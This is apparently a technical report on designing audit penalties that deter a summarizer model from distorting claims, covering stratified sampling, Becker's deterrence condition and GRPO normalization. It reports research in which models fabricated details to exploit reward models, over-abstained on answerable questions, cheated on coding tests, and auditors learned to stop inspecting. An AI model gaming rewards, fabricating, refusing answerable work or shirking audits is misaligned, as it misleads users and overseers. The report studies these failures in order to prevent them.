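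Experiments with chat models suggest that more frequent checks can be worth the extra work. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* raised the share of audited responses from 2% to 20% and lowered the fine to match. The trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, rose by about four points. Rare audits with large fines barely improved on no audits.

### Sorting claims by type before the draw

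In *stratified sampling*, the trainer sorts the claims into types, draws a set number from each, and divides each flag by the probability of checking a claim of that type. Suppose 10 of the 40 claims contain numbers or hedges such as "may". The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate for a summary with two distortions when the trainer checks four claims.

| How the trainer chooses four claims | Both distortions among the 10 | Both among the other 30 |
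|---|---|---|
| At random from all 40 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 from the 10, 3 from the other 30 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 from the 10, 1 from the other 30 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

Drawing claims from each group in proportion to its size reduces the noise very little. Concentrating on the 10 claims halves the noise if the distortions are among them, but nearly doubles it if they are not, because a flag among the other 30 counts as 30 distortions. The estimate is correct on average in every row.

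The classical rule, *Neyman allocation*, draws from each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. A trainer has to estimate that standard deviation from past checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the rule to audits of model answers, starting from five confidence bands. It merges adjacent bands until each has at least 25 answers, gives every band at least one audit, and assigns each further audit to the band where it reduces the variance most. Guaranteeing every group a check also keeps the check probability from falling to zero.

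Li and colleagues tried something similar during training on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can cheat by changing the target number. Their unbiased correction had lost accuracy when they audited all groups at the same rate. They then lowered the rate for groups where many responses passed the basic test, keeping the expected budget the same. Accuracy on new problems was 6.8 points higher than with the uniform rate, which recovered most of the loss. However, this was a single run, and choosing the rates took 5,250 strong checks on separate responses, compared with 1,498 during the run.

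### Reading one source for a whole group

The main work in a spot-check is usually reading the source, and the summaries in a group all describe the same documents. The trainer can therefore draw one source at random and have the checker compare it with every summary in the group. Suppose each of eight summaries makes two claims about each of 20 sources, and no claim depends on more than one source. A single reading covers 16 claims. Each claim still has a 1/20 chance of being checked, so the average reward is the same as with a separate draw for each summary.

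The advantage depends on the difference between summaries. Suppose Summary B misreports two sources, once each, and Summary E misreports one source once, so the true difference is 1. The table shows how much the estimated difference varies.

| Sources checked | Readings | Standard deviation if E repeats one of B's distortions | Standard deviation if E misreports a third source |
|---|---|---|---|
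| One random source for each summary | 8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| One random source for all eight | 1 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Eight random sources for all eight | 8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

When two summaries contain the same distortion, a shared check flags both or neither, so it cannot make one look better by chance. When they misreport different sources, sharing a draw makes the comparison slightly noisier. Sharing helps most when the trainer uses the readings it frees up to check more sources. With eight shared readings, the check probability rises to 0.4 and a flag counts as only 2.5 distortions. If E repeats none of B's distortions, the trainer needs about 19 summaries of each kind, compared with 220 if the same number of readings is used for separate draws.

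The checker must still compare 128 claims with the eight sources, which would take time even after reading them. The reward is also noisier when a summary's distortions are concentrated in its account of one source, because a draw catches all of them or none. But someone who has read a whole source can notice when a summary leaves out an important finding, which checking individual claims cannot reveal.

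No experiment discussed here tested shared-source checks on summarizers. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared audits of whole groups with audits of single responses. When only part of a group was audited, chance largely determined which of several similar cheating responses was penalized, and they found that this added a lot of noise to a single update. Auditing the whole group removes that noise, but the effect on training was mixed. With a mild penalty, whole-group audits left slightly less cheating than separate audits in three runs. With a heavy penalty, whole-group audits failed to suppress cheating in either of two runs. Separate audits suppressed it in one run, but in the other the share of cheating responses rose to 13.7%. Those runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes the average update as well as the noise.

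### Starting from a prediction

A trainer can also use a cheap program to predict every verdict and use spot-checks to correct the predictions. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the checker would flag claim i. The trainer replaces each unknown verdict $v_i$ with

$$\hat v_i = p_i + \frac{I_i}{q}\,(v_i - p_i),$$

where $I_i$ is again 1 for claims in the draw and 0 for the rest. For an unchecked claim, the estimate is simply the prediction. For a checked claim, the trainer adds the prediction's error, divided by the check probability. Since $I_i$ averages q, the estimate averages $p_i + (v_i - p_i) = v_i$, however bad the prediction. The trainer must fix the prediction before learning the verdict, and the draw must remain random. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method of this kind in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, which *A Statistical Framework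 for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) cites in work on AI-generated preference labels.

If the trainer draws claims independently, the variance of the estimated total is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-p_i)^2,$$

so only the prediction errors contribute noise. Suppose the program gives each distorted claim a probability of 0.5 and each honest one 0.02. With two of 40 claims checked, the standard deviation for two distortions falls from 6.1 to 3.2. The trainer can now tell one distortion from two with 61 summaries of each kind instead of 224.

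The correction also makes a draw more useful when it finds no distortions. The predictions for Summary B, which has two distortions, add up to 1.76. If the draw contains two honest claims, whose predictions add up to 0.04, the correction subtracts 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 from that total. B then loses 0.96 points, which nearly cancels the full point its distortions earned from the cheap reward. If the draw contains one distortion, B loses about 11.4 points instead of 20. The average loss over all draws is still 2. An entirely honest summary loses nothing on any draw.

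Bad predictions can increase the noise. If the program gave every honest claim a probability of 0.5 and every distorted one 0, the standard deviation for B would be 9.1. The trainer can limit this by multiplying all predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from past checks. A weight of 0 gives the plain spot-check formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which combines human judgments with predictions to rank models, finds that estimating such a weight from the same data has a negligible effect in large samples. Using this correction in training requires running the predictor on every claim, and a good predictor probably needs to read at least the cited passages.

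### Replacing the checks with a learned checker

A trainer might instead fit a model to past verdicts and use its predictions as the penalty, without further checks. This removes the noise from the random draw and makes the penalty for a single summary more accurate. In the last example, the predictor alone would deduct 1.76 points from Summary B, much closer to the correct 2 than a typical spot-check estimate.

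However, its errors do not average out over training. Suppose it gives a claim with a missing "may" the same 0.02 as an accurate claim. Dropping "may" then earns half a point with no added penalty, so the reward favors dropping it everywhere. Under the corrected estimate, the same error would only bring back noise, because random checks would still deduct one point per distortion on average.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows how training exploits a reward model's blind spots. Its two reward models agreed with a stronger reference on about 80% of response pairs, but neither checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary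 factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Both reward models had learned from overall preferences. A model trained on source-check verdicts should have fewer blind spots of this kind, but training would still reward the policy for exploiting those that remain.

In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a proposed change would improve a machine-learning program. Testing a change can require training another model, so they used the critic's prediction when it was confident and tested only the other cases. This allowed 2.75 times as many policy updates for the same number of tests. But on a benchmark, their two critics predicted "improve", "tie" or "lose" correctly only 60.7% and 63.3% of the time. If a critic is confidently wrong about some kind of change, no test will correct it. Testing a random 1% of the confident cases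 and applying the correction above would remove that bias on average, but each error found there would count a hundred times.

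## How large the penalty must be when detection is rare

Averaging over many summaries removes the noise from a spot-check reward but doesn't strengthen a weak penalty. The trainer has to know how large the penalty must be for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty, and how much a penalty of that size harms honest claims.

### The condition for a single claim

Suppose the model can word a claim honestly or distort it, and the distorted wording earns g more from the cheap reward. The trainer draws the claim with probability q, and the checker flags it with probability s if it is distorted and f if it is honest, at a cost of F points. Relative to the cheap reward of the honest wording, the average rewards are

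$$\text{honest: } -qfF, \qquad \text{distorted: } g - qsF .$$

The honest wording therefore earns more when

$$q\,(s-f)\,F > g .$$

With g = 0.2, q = 0.05, s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, F must exceed 0.2/(0.05 × 0.58), or about 6.9, which is more than 34 times what the distortion earns. The false-flag rate raises the threshold because honest claims are sometimes penalized too, so distorting a claim adds less to the expected penalty. In the earlier example of four summaries, where each distortion earned 0.5 and the checker made no mistakes, the threshold was 10.

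If the trainer uses inverse-probability weighting and sets F = L/q, where L is what a full check would deduct per flag, the condition becomes L(s − f) > g. This no longer depends on the check probability, so weighting makes up for rare checks, but the trainer still has to choose an L large enough for the checker's error rates and the gain from distortion. With L = 1 and the error rates above, honest summaries have a higher expected reward than distorted ones whenever the gain from distortion is less than 0.58.

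A single penalty has to deter many kinds of distortion, so it must be large enough to deter the kind with the largest g/(s − f). If dropping "may" earns 0.5 and the checker flags it only 20% of the time, F must exceed 0.5/(0.05 × 0.18), or about 56. If the checker flags some kind of distortion no more often than it flags honest claims, no penalty is large enough.

The trainer can estimate s by planting known distortions among the claims sent to the checker. Measuring g for a known distortion is even easier, because the trainer can score the same summary with and without the distortion, using the reward that doesn't require opening a source, and take the difference. Both methods cover only distortions that someone has thought of, and the model may find others during training.

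### What honest claims pay

Each honest claim lowers the reward by qfF on average. With a penalty F of 6.9, that is 0.05 × 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.007 points. A summary with 40 honest claims therefore loses 0.28 points on average, more than the 0.2 points that one distortion earns.

Checking more claims doesn't reduce this cost if the trainer lowers the penalty to match. At the threshold, F = g/(q(s − f)), so the average cost of an honest claim is

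$$qfF = \frac{g f}{s-f},$$

which does not depend on q. Only the size and frequency of the losses change. With two of 40 claims checked, an entirely honest summary has a 4% chance of a false flag, which costs 6.9 points. If the trainer checks one claim in a hundred, the chance falls to about 0.8%, but the threshold penalty rises to 34.

The checker's error rates do affect the average cost. The table assumes g = 0.2 and q = 0.05.

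| Detection rate (s) | False-flag rate (f) | Threshold penalty | Cost per honest claim | Cost of 40 honest claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 6.9 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.040 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 14.3 | 0.014 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 20.0 | 0.100 | 4.0 |

The model can avoid the penalty by leaving a claim out. Suppose that including an honest claim adds c to the reward before any penalty. Including it honestly is the model's best option only if F is above g/(q(s − f)), so that distortion doesn't pay, and below c/(qf), so that omission doesn't pay. With the original error rates, any penalty between 6.9 and 100 works for a claim worth 0.1. No penalty works for a claim worth 0.005, because the model earns most by distorting it if the penalty is below about 6.8 and by omitting it if the penalty is higher.

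Claims that add little to the reward model's rating may still matter to readers. Leaving out a sentence that reports that two of the twenty studies found no effect may barely change the rating, but the summary then misrepresents its sources, and checks on individual claims cannot detect the omission.

False flags also encourage hedging. If a checker wrongly flags a firm statement 2% of the time and a vaguer one 0.5% of the time, the vaguer wording avoids an average loss of about 0.005 points per claim. The model gains by using it wherever doing so lowers the cheap reward by less than that. When the source is definite, hedging distorts it, and many checkers would probably let that pass. True but surprising claims are likely to be penalized most. If the checker wrongly flags them 20% of the time, each one loses an average of 0.07 points at the same penalty.

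Having a second reader confirm every flag is more robust than replacing each verdict v with (v − f)/(s − f), which would remove the average penalty on honest claims only if they all had the same false-flag rate. In a summary with two distortions among 40 claims, a full check would produce 1.2 correct flags and 0.76 false ones on average, so nearly two in five flags would be false. Suppose the second reader overturns 80% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones. The threshold penalty rises slightly, to 7.5, but the expected penalty on 40 honest claims falls from 0.28 to 0.06. The second reader has little to read, because the first checker flags only about 5% of the claims drawn.

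Regulators who use AI to find violations have a similar problem. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) argues that when people with limited time must review the AI's flags, its false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

### Trading probability for severity

Gary Becker proposed the penalty condition in 1968, in an article on the economics of crime later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, an offence that yields Y and carries a fine F with probability p is profitable when Y is greater than pF. Raising either the probability or the severity of punishment can therefore make an offence unprofitable,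 according to an overview on FindLaw.

Catching offenders costs much more than raising a fine. Becker cites an estimate that in 1965 American authorities spent about $500 for each reported major felony and about $2,000 for each person arrested. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarizes Becker's conclusion that, because fighting crime is also costly, society's total loss is smallest at some level of crime above zero, and the authorities should choose the probability and severity of punishment to minimize that loss. A trainer may likewise be tempted to save money by raising the penalty instead of checking more summaries, since reading sources takes hours and multiplying a penalty by ten takes no time.

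Checking half as many claims and doubling the penalty leaves the product pF unchanged, but economists have found reasons to doubt that only this product matters for people. In *The Optimal Tradeoff between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1979), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that rare, heavy fines may no longer be best when people are risk-averse. Such people suffer from the risk itself, so smaller, more frequent fines can be better for society even though they cost more to enforce.

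Evidence on offenders also favours frequent punishment. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than its severity does, and he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of later research on crime, reached a similar conclusion. Risk aversion cannot explain this, since a risk-averse person fears a rare heavy fine more than a frequent light one that costs the same on average.

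### How a trained policy differs from a rational offender

Training on exact averages would come close to Becker's model. Suppose the policy distorts a certain claim with probability π and words it honestly otherwise. A single parameter, the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), controls this choice. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that parameter is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\,g - q(s-f)F\,\big].$$

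The bracket is negative exactly when the penalty condition holds, and training then makes the distortion less likely. Only the average penalty matters, so this idealized policy is risk-neutral.

The factor π(1 − π) has no counterpart in Becker's model, where a rational offender would stop as soon as he learned that the expected penalty exceeded the gain. A policy that distorts 99% of the time changes at only about one twenty-fifth of the speed of one that distorts half the time, because it seldom produces the honest wording for comparison. If it never produces that wording, the policy gradient has nothing to reinforce. A penalty above the threshold may therefore take a long time to undo an established habit.

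A policy learns from the rewards its own summaries received, so a penalty of 1,000 points has no effect until a checker flags one of them. People can also respond to a penalty they have only heard about. For this reason, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes the behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to reason about rewards or know the check probability.

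A model could still respond to a threat in its instructions, but that is a different mechanism, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies theories of crime to coding agents that can cheat on tests. A stated threat of review deterred cheating in one of the models registered for the study, while a sentence stating the rule deterred it in all of them. About a third of the cheating agents considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught.

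Finally, a trained policy keeps its learned behavior after the checks end. An offender who knows that the police have left town can change plans, but a deployed summarizer's parameters stay fixed unless someone trains it again. This helps the trainer if the checks have made honesty habitual, but it helps less if the model has learned to recognize situations where checks occur.

### When the checker is trained too

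Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's condition to a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to inspect the answers. The solver receives $r_A$ if the audit finds the answer acceptable or if there is no audit, and $r_M$ if the audit finds it misaligned, meaning contrary to what the designer wants. It also gains Ω from misaligned answers. If the auditor inspects with probability p, the solver's *deterrence margin* is

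$$p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega .$$

A positive margin deters misalignment. The gap $r_A - r_M$ corresponds to the penalty F in this report's notation, and Ω corresponds to the gain g. For auditors who make mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues multiply the gap by the difference between the true-positive rate s and the false-positive rate f, so the margin becomes q(s − f)F − g.

The analysis also covers solvers that sometimes fail to do what they attempt. If an attempt at an honest answer turns out misaligned with probability ε, and an attempt at a misaligned answer turns out honest equally often, the penalty term is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 8.6. The same would apply to a summarizer that sometimes misreads its sources, although its attempted distortions would probably turn out true less often than its honest attempts go wrong.

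The larger problem arises when the auditor is also a model in training. Suppose it earns 1 point for catching a misaligned answer, loses 0.2 for a false alarm and pays 0.1 for each audit. If a share a of the answers is aligned, an audit earns on average

$$(1-a) - 0.2a - 0.1 = 0.9 - 1.2a .$$

Once more than 75% of the answers are aligned, the auditor loses points by inspecting, so training makes it inspect less. The solver then has more reason to misbehave.

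The two incentives balance at a single point, where 75% of answers are aligned and the auditor inspects with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M). If Ω is 0.2 and the penalty gap is 4, that probability is 5%. Doubling the gap to 8 lowers it to 2.5% but leaves the share of aligned answers at 75%, because the less frequent inspections offset the heavier penalty. Agarwal and colleagues note that training may not settle at this point, and they propose changing the rewards as the two models adapt.

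They tested this on programming problems, with one 7-billion-parameter model as the solver and another as the auditor. The solver either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor either wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or abstained. Every 150 training steps (75 for each model), a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced the best results on separate problems. Two baselines kept their rewards fixed, one at the controller's default set and the other at zeros and ones. A third baseline trained only the solver. The table gives wrong programs as a share of all 1,600 samples on 200 validation problems.

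| Training | Wrong programs (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 |
| Solver alone | 62.2 |
| Both models, rewards of 0 and 1 | 60.8 |
| Both models, default rewards | 59.8 |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6 |

Part of this improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every problem, 86% of its programs for problems it would have skipped were wrong, compared with 58% overall. It had therefore mostly skipped problems it could not solve. On a separate benchmark of recent contest problems, it wrote fewer wrong programs than the model trained with zeros and ones (57% compared with 84%), but also solved fewer problems. Each condition had only one training run.

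In the run with default rewards, the auditor's incentive failed in practice. The auditor gained 1 point for catching a wrong program and lost 1 for a false alarm, but it earned 0.05 for abstaining on a correct program and lost nothing for abstaining on a wrong one. Midway through training, it abstained 99.7% of the time.

In a spot-check scheme, the trainer's random draw fixes q, so the checker cannot choose to look at fewer claims. But a trained checker could learn to pass the drawn claims without reading them carefully, which would lower s. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a random share of unflagged answers to a separate judge and penalizing the auditor for errors the judge finds. The judge's share must stay hidden from both models until they have answered. They did not test this protocol.

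Another run supports the earlier point about omission. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, with 1 point for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. It ended up abstaining on 97.5% of the validation problems. A solver maximizing its reward would have attempted many more, since the solver that had to attempt every problem got 42% of them right, which would have earned an average of 0.42 points under these rewards. The trained solver probably abstained so often because abstaining was the best response in every group where all the attempts failed. The output for abstaining is the same on every problem, so the model could easily carry it over to problems it was able to solve. A summarizer that learns to leave out risky claims could just as easily start leaving out sound ones.

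### Testing equal expected fines

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* is the closest test of Becker's trade-off in training. The audited policy answered general chat prompts. Both the policy and its reward model, the *proxy*, came from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Two larger reward models supplied the *gold reward*, which stood in for true quality. The researchers defined *rent*, ρ, as the proxy score minus the gold score, with both measured in standard deviations over a reference set of responses.

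An unaudited response received its proxy score $z_p$. With probability p, an audit replaced this with the gold score $z_g$ and fined any rent above a tolerance τ:

$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent before reinforcement learning. The researchers held the expected fine pF at 1 and varied the audit probability. The win rate below is how often two language-model judges preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's on 300 prompts. The *capture index* is the share of the gain in proxy reward that is not matched by a gain in gold reward. The fourth column, calculated from the formula, gives the average loss for each extra point of rent above the tolerance.

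| Condition | Audit probability | Fine (F) | Average loss per point of rent | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0 | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Audits without a fine | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Rare audits, heavy fine | 0.02 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, mild fine | 0.2 | 5 | 1.20 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
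| Gold reward for every response | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Each condition had three training runs, except the last, which had two. In a regression across the three conditions with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for every tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.065. If only the expected fine mattered, the slope would have been close to zero.

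Rare, heavy penalties halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. Gold reward ended at 1.72, compared with 1.67 without audits. The index therefore fell mainly because the policy earned less unbacked proxy reward.

The researchers attribute part of the frequency effect to noise. Their algorithm did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so penalties entered the update at full size, and a few penalized responses could dominate it. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits, and −1.3 with no audits. Dividing by the standard deviation limits such extremes, but it also limits how much a larger penalty can achieve.

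The comparison is confounded because more frequent audits also bring more gold reward into training. The fourth column shows how this affects the incentive. For each additional point of unbacked proxy reward, the policy gains 1 point but loses an average of p points because audits replace the proxy score, and another 1 point through the fine. The net loss is 0.02 points with rare audits and 0.20 with frequent ones. Below the tolerance, where there is no fine, the average deduction per point of rent is still ten times as large with frequent audits as with rare ones.

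To check for this, the researchers ran audits without fines at p = 0.05. The win rate rose by only 0.014 over no audits, so they concluded that deterrence explained most of the improvement. The results from the three main conditions also suggest that gold reward is unlikely to be the full explanation. Nearly all the improvement came between 2% and 5%, where the share of audited responses grew by only three percentage points, and very little came between 5% and 20%, where it grew by fifteen. However, the win rate varied a good deal across runs at 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the exact shape of this trend is uncertain. A control without fines at 20% would have helped to separate the effects of deterrence and gold reward.

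The short pilot runs used to choose the expected fine give some support for a threshold. Full gold reward lowered the average rent from 0.264 to −0.091. Expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 produced 17% and 20% of that reduction, while an expected fine of 1 produced 44%. With the two smaller fines, extra rent above the tolerance still increased the expected reward after the fine. Rent fell gradually as the fine increased, as expected in short runs with a penalty on drift from the starting model.

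These results are a reason to check a summarizer often, with moderate penalties, when the budget allows. The evidence is indirect because the audits covered whole chat responses without source documents, and the fine scaled with the size of the violation. A spot-check usually gives a yes-or-no verdict on one claim, which probably makes rare penalties even noisier.

### How much a fabrication can earn

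The penalty condition is only useful with a realistic value for g. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* provides one through the fabrication test described earlier. The test compared the reward models' scores for answers that made up details with their scores for honest answers, which said that the model could not verify the item.

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen-based reward model rated fabricated answers higher than honest ones, by 0.46 standard deviations for one starting model and 0.73 for the other. The gold reward rated the fabrications 0.80 to 1.12 lower. If a spot-check covers one answer in twenty, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.02 as before, the penalty would have to exceed 16 standard deviations for the first model and 25 for the second. These gains are averages over different answers, which may also differ in length and style. A single fabricated claim in a long summary might raise the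 reward less, but 0.2 is not an exaggerated value for g.

Some errors raise the reward much less. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored between 0.01 lower and 0.18 higher than other answers from the same starting models. Training left this behaviour roughly unchanged. A small penalty might be enough to reduce errors that add so little reward, if the checker recognizes them.

The audit rule with an expected fine of 1 should have discouraged fabrication on average. Fabricated answers had at least 1.5 points more rent than honest ones under the Qwen-based reward model, so if most of that rent was above the tolerance, the expected loss would exceed the gain of 0.46 to 0.73. But the researchers tested for fabrication only in models trained without audits, so it is unknown whether the audits reduced it.

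The other reward model, based on Llama, shows that comparing scores for honest and fabricated answers is not enough to predict the effect of training. It scored fabrications from the Llama starting model 0.56 standard deviations above honest answers, yet training against it cut that model's fabrication rate from 95% to 30%. The policy learned instead to explain how to look up the answer, which the reward model scored higher than either. It also did this for ordinary questions, where its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

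## What the training algorithm does to a rare large penalty

The penalty threshold assumes that a penalty of F points counts as F points in training, but rewards affect the model only through the advantage. The usual version of GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. That division can remove almost all of the effect of the penalty's size.

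### One flagged summary among eight

Suppose eight summaries of the same request have equal rewards before any penalty, and the checker flags one of them, which subtracts a penalty F from its reward. The flagged summary is then 7F/8 below the group's mean, and the other seven are F/8 above it. Dividing these differences by the group's standard deviation, F/√8, cancels F. The flagged summary therefore has an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others has +0.35, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100.

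Li and colleagues prove that, for a group of any size G, no response's advantage can fall below −(G − 1)/√G after the division. They also prove that as a single response's reward falls without limit, its advantage approaches that bound and the advantage of every other response approaches +1/√G.

In practice the cheap rewards differ between summaries. In the table's example, the flagged summary has a cheap reward of 7 and the other seven have 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7.

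| Penalty | Flagged summary | Unflagged, cheap reward 7 | Unflagged, cheap reward 5 | Flagged summary without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.05 | +1.05 | −1.35 | +0.9 |
| 4 | −2.02 | +1.06 | −0.48 | −2.6 |
| 20 | −2.46 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −16.6 |
| 100 | −2.47 | +0.38 | +0.32 | −86.6 |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 20 makes the push against the flagged summary about a fifth stronger, and raising it from 20 to 100 adds less than 1%. The larger penalties also remove most of the difference between the unflagged summaries. An unflagged summary that scored 5 becomes more likely, even though it is among the worst in the group. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes the same problem with reward models that occasionally give an extreme score. One outlier shifts the group's mean so far that the other advantages shrink towards zero or change sign.

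### The largest gain a rare flag can deter

Because the advantage has a floor, some distortions pay however large the penalty is. Take a summary that is average for its group except for one distortion, which raises its cheap reward by g. Let σ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the checker flags nothing. An unflagged summary then has an advantage of about (7/8)g/σ, and a flagged one has −2.47 at worst. If the checker flags it 5% of the time, its average advantage is negative only when

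$$0.05 \times 2.47 \;>\; 0.95 \times \tfrac{7}{8}\,\frac{g}{\sigma},$$

which means that g must be below about 0.15σ. To deter a distortion worth half a standard deviation, the checker would have to flag about 15% of the summaries that contain it. The fabricated answers in the previous section earned 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations. Those were standard deviations over a whole reference set, and summaries of one request probably vary less, which would make the gain larger relative to σ.

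The worst case is a group in which all the other summaries earn the same reward. The distorted summary then has an advantage of +2.47 when the draw misses the distortion, even if the distortion raised its reward by only a hundredth of a point, and −2.47 when the checker flags it. Training therefore discourages the distortion only if the checker flags it more than half the time. With two summaries per request, the sizes of the gain and the penalty make no difference in any group because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

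Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, works out how this depends on the group. In his example, an agent chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The gamble has the lower average reward, so training should make it less likely. The table shows the expected update for an agent that currently picks each option half the time. A positive number means the gamble becomes more likely.

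| Group size | Division, separate outcomes | Division, one shared outcome | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

In the middle column, every response that gambles gets the same outcome. The update then depends only on how often the gamble beats the safe option, so a larger group doesn't help. Without the division, the update has the right sign in every row. These are exact calculations for a choice between two actions, and Gupta did not train a language model.

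A distortion is the same kind of gamble, with a small gain on most draws and a large loss on a few. The shared outcome corresponds to checking a whole group against the same source, which was suggested earlier as a way to reduce noise. When combined with the division, this method can push the update in the wrong direction, so a trainer who uses it should leave the division out.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds a similar shift when a policy may answer a question or abstain. The penalty for wrong answers was large enough that answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 81.8%. Under GRPO, the policy learned to answer whenever that chance exceeded 50%.

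### When every summary contains the same distortion

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight summaries change "may reduce" to "reduces" and the checker flags one of them, training pushes against "reduces" with a weight of 2.47 in that summary. It pushes towards "reduces" with a weight of 0.35 in each of the other seven, which also totals 2.47, so the flag gives no direct net push against the distortion. The summaries differ in other ways, so the update may still change how often the model drops "may", but not in any consistent direction. A full check would not help either, because it would lower all eight rewards equally and leave every advantage at zero.

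A flag pushes harder against the distorted wording when more summaries in the group are honest. In a group of eight summaries with otherwise equal rewards, if two keep the "may" and one of the other six is flagged, the distorted wording gets a total advantage of −0.71. If seven keep it and the eighth is flagged, the total is −2.47.

According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), some methods replace the group's mean with a constant, so that groups with identical rewards still produce an update. A heavy penalty would then discourage a distortion even when all eight summaries share it, but the effect is weak if the model almost never uses the honest wording.

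Other methods discard groups with identical rewards. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased estimates, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. Keeping only groups with a flag would also introduce bias, because the draw would decide which groups are used, and the average over all draws would no longer equal the full-check reward.

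### Leaving out the division

Without the division, the flagged summary in the first example has an advantage of −7F/8, so the penalty grows in proportion to F and the threshold from the previous section applies. Subtracting the mean of a group that includes the summary itself shrinks the average update to 7/8 of the true gradient but keeps its direction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, shows that the 7/8 factor disappears if the trainer subtracts the average reward of the other seven summaries instead.

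The disadvantage is that a few flagged summaries can dominate an update. This noise seems to have spoiled the runs with rare, heavy fines in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, a step that Liu and colleagues remove as well. This division makes the penalty per token half as large for a flagged summary of 1,000 tokens as for one of 500, so training favours the longer responses among those penalized.

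### Clipping and adaptive optimizers

Trainers have several other ways to keep a large penalty from damaging the model, and each of them changes what the penalty does.

The simplest thing a training algorithm can do to a rare large penalty is cap it. If the trainer never deducts more than 10 points from a summary, a 20-point flag counts as 10, and two flags count no more than one. With q = 0.05, one distortion then lowers the reward by half a point on average instead of a full point, so distortions that earn more than half a point again raise the expected reward. Raising F above the cap has no effect.

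GRPO also uses a limit on policy updates from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. When a trainer takes several steps on the same batch, the algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the summary. Once the probability of a token in a penalized summary has fallen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, that token stops contributing to the update. The limit doesn't apply to the first step, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. A larger F therefore makes the first step larger and may move the model past the limit in that step alone, but it has no further effect once the limit is reached.

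Gradient clipping shortens the gradient of the whole batch when it exceeds a set length. Suppose that 19 batches each push towards a distortion with a strength of 0.3, and the twentieth contains a flag that pushes against it with a strength of 10. Without clipping, the total is 5.7 − 10 = −4.3, so the model should learn to avoid the distortion. If the trainer clips gradients at a length of 1, the total becomes 5.7 − 1 = +4.7, and the model learns to distort. Once the gradient exceeds the clipping length, a larger penalty F only turns the clipped gradient further towards the flagged summary and away from the rest of the batch.

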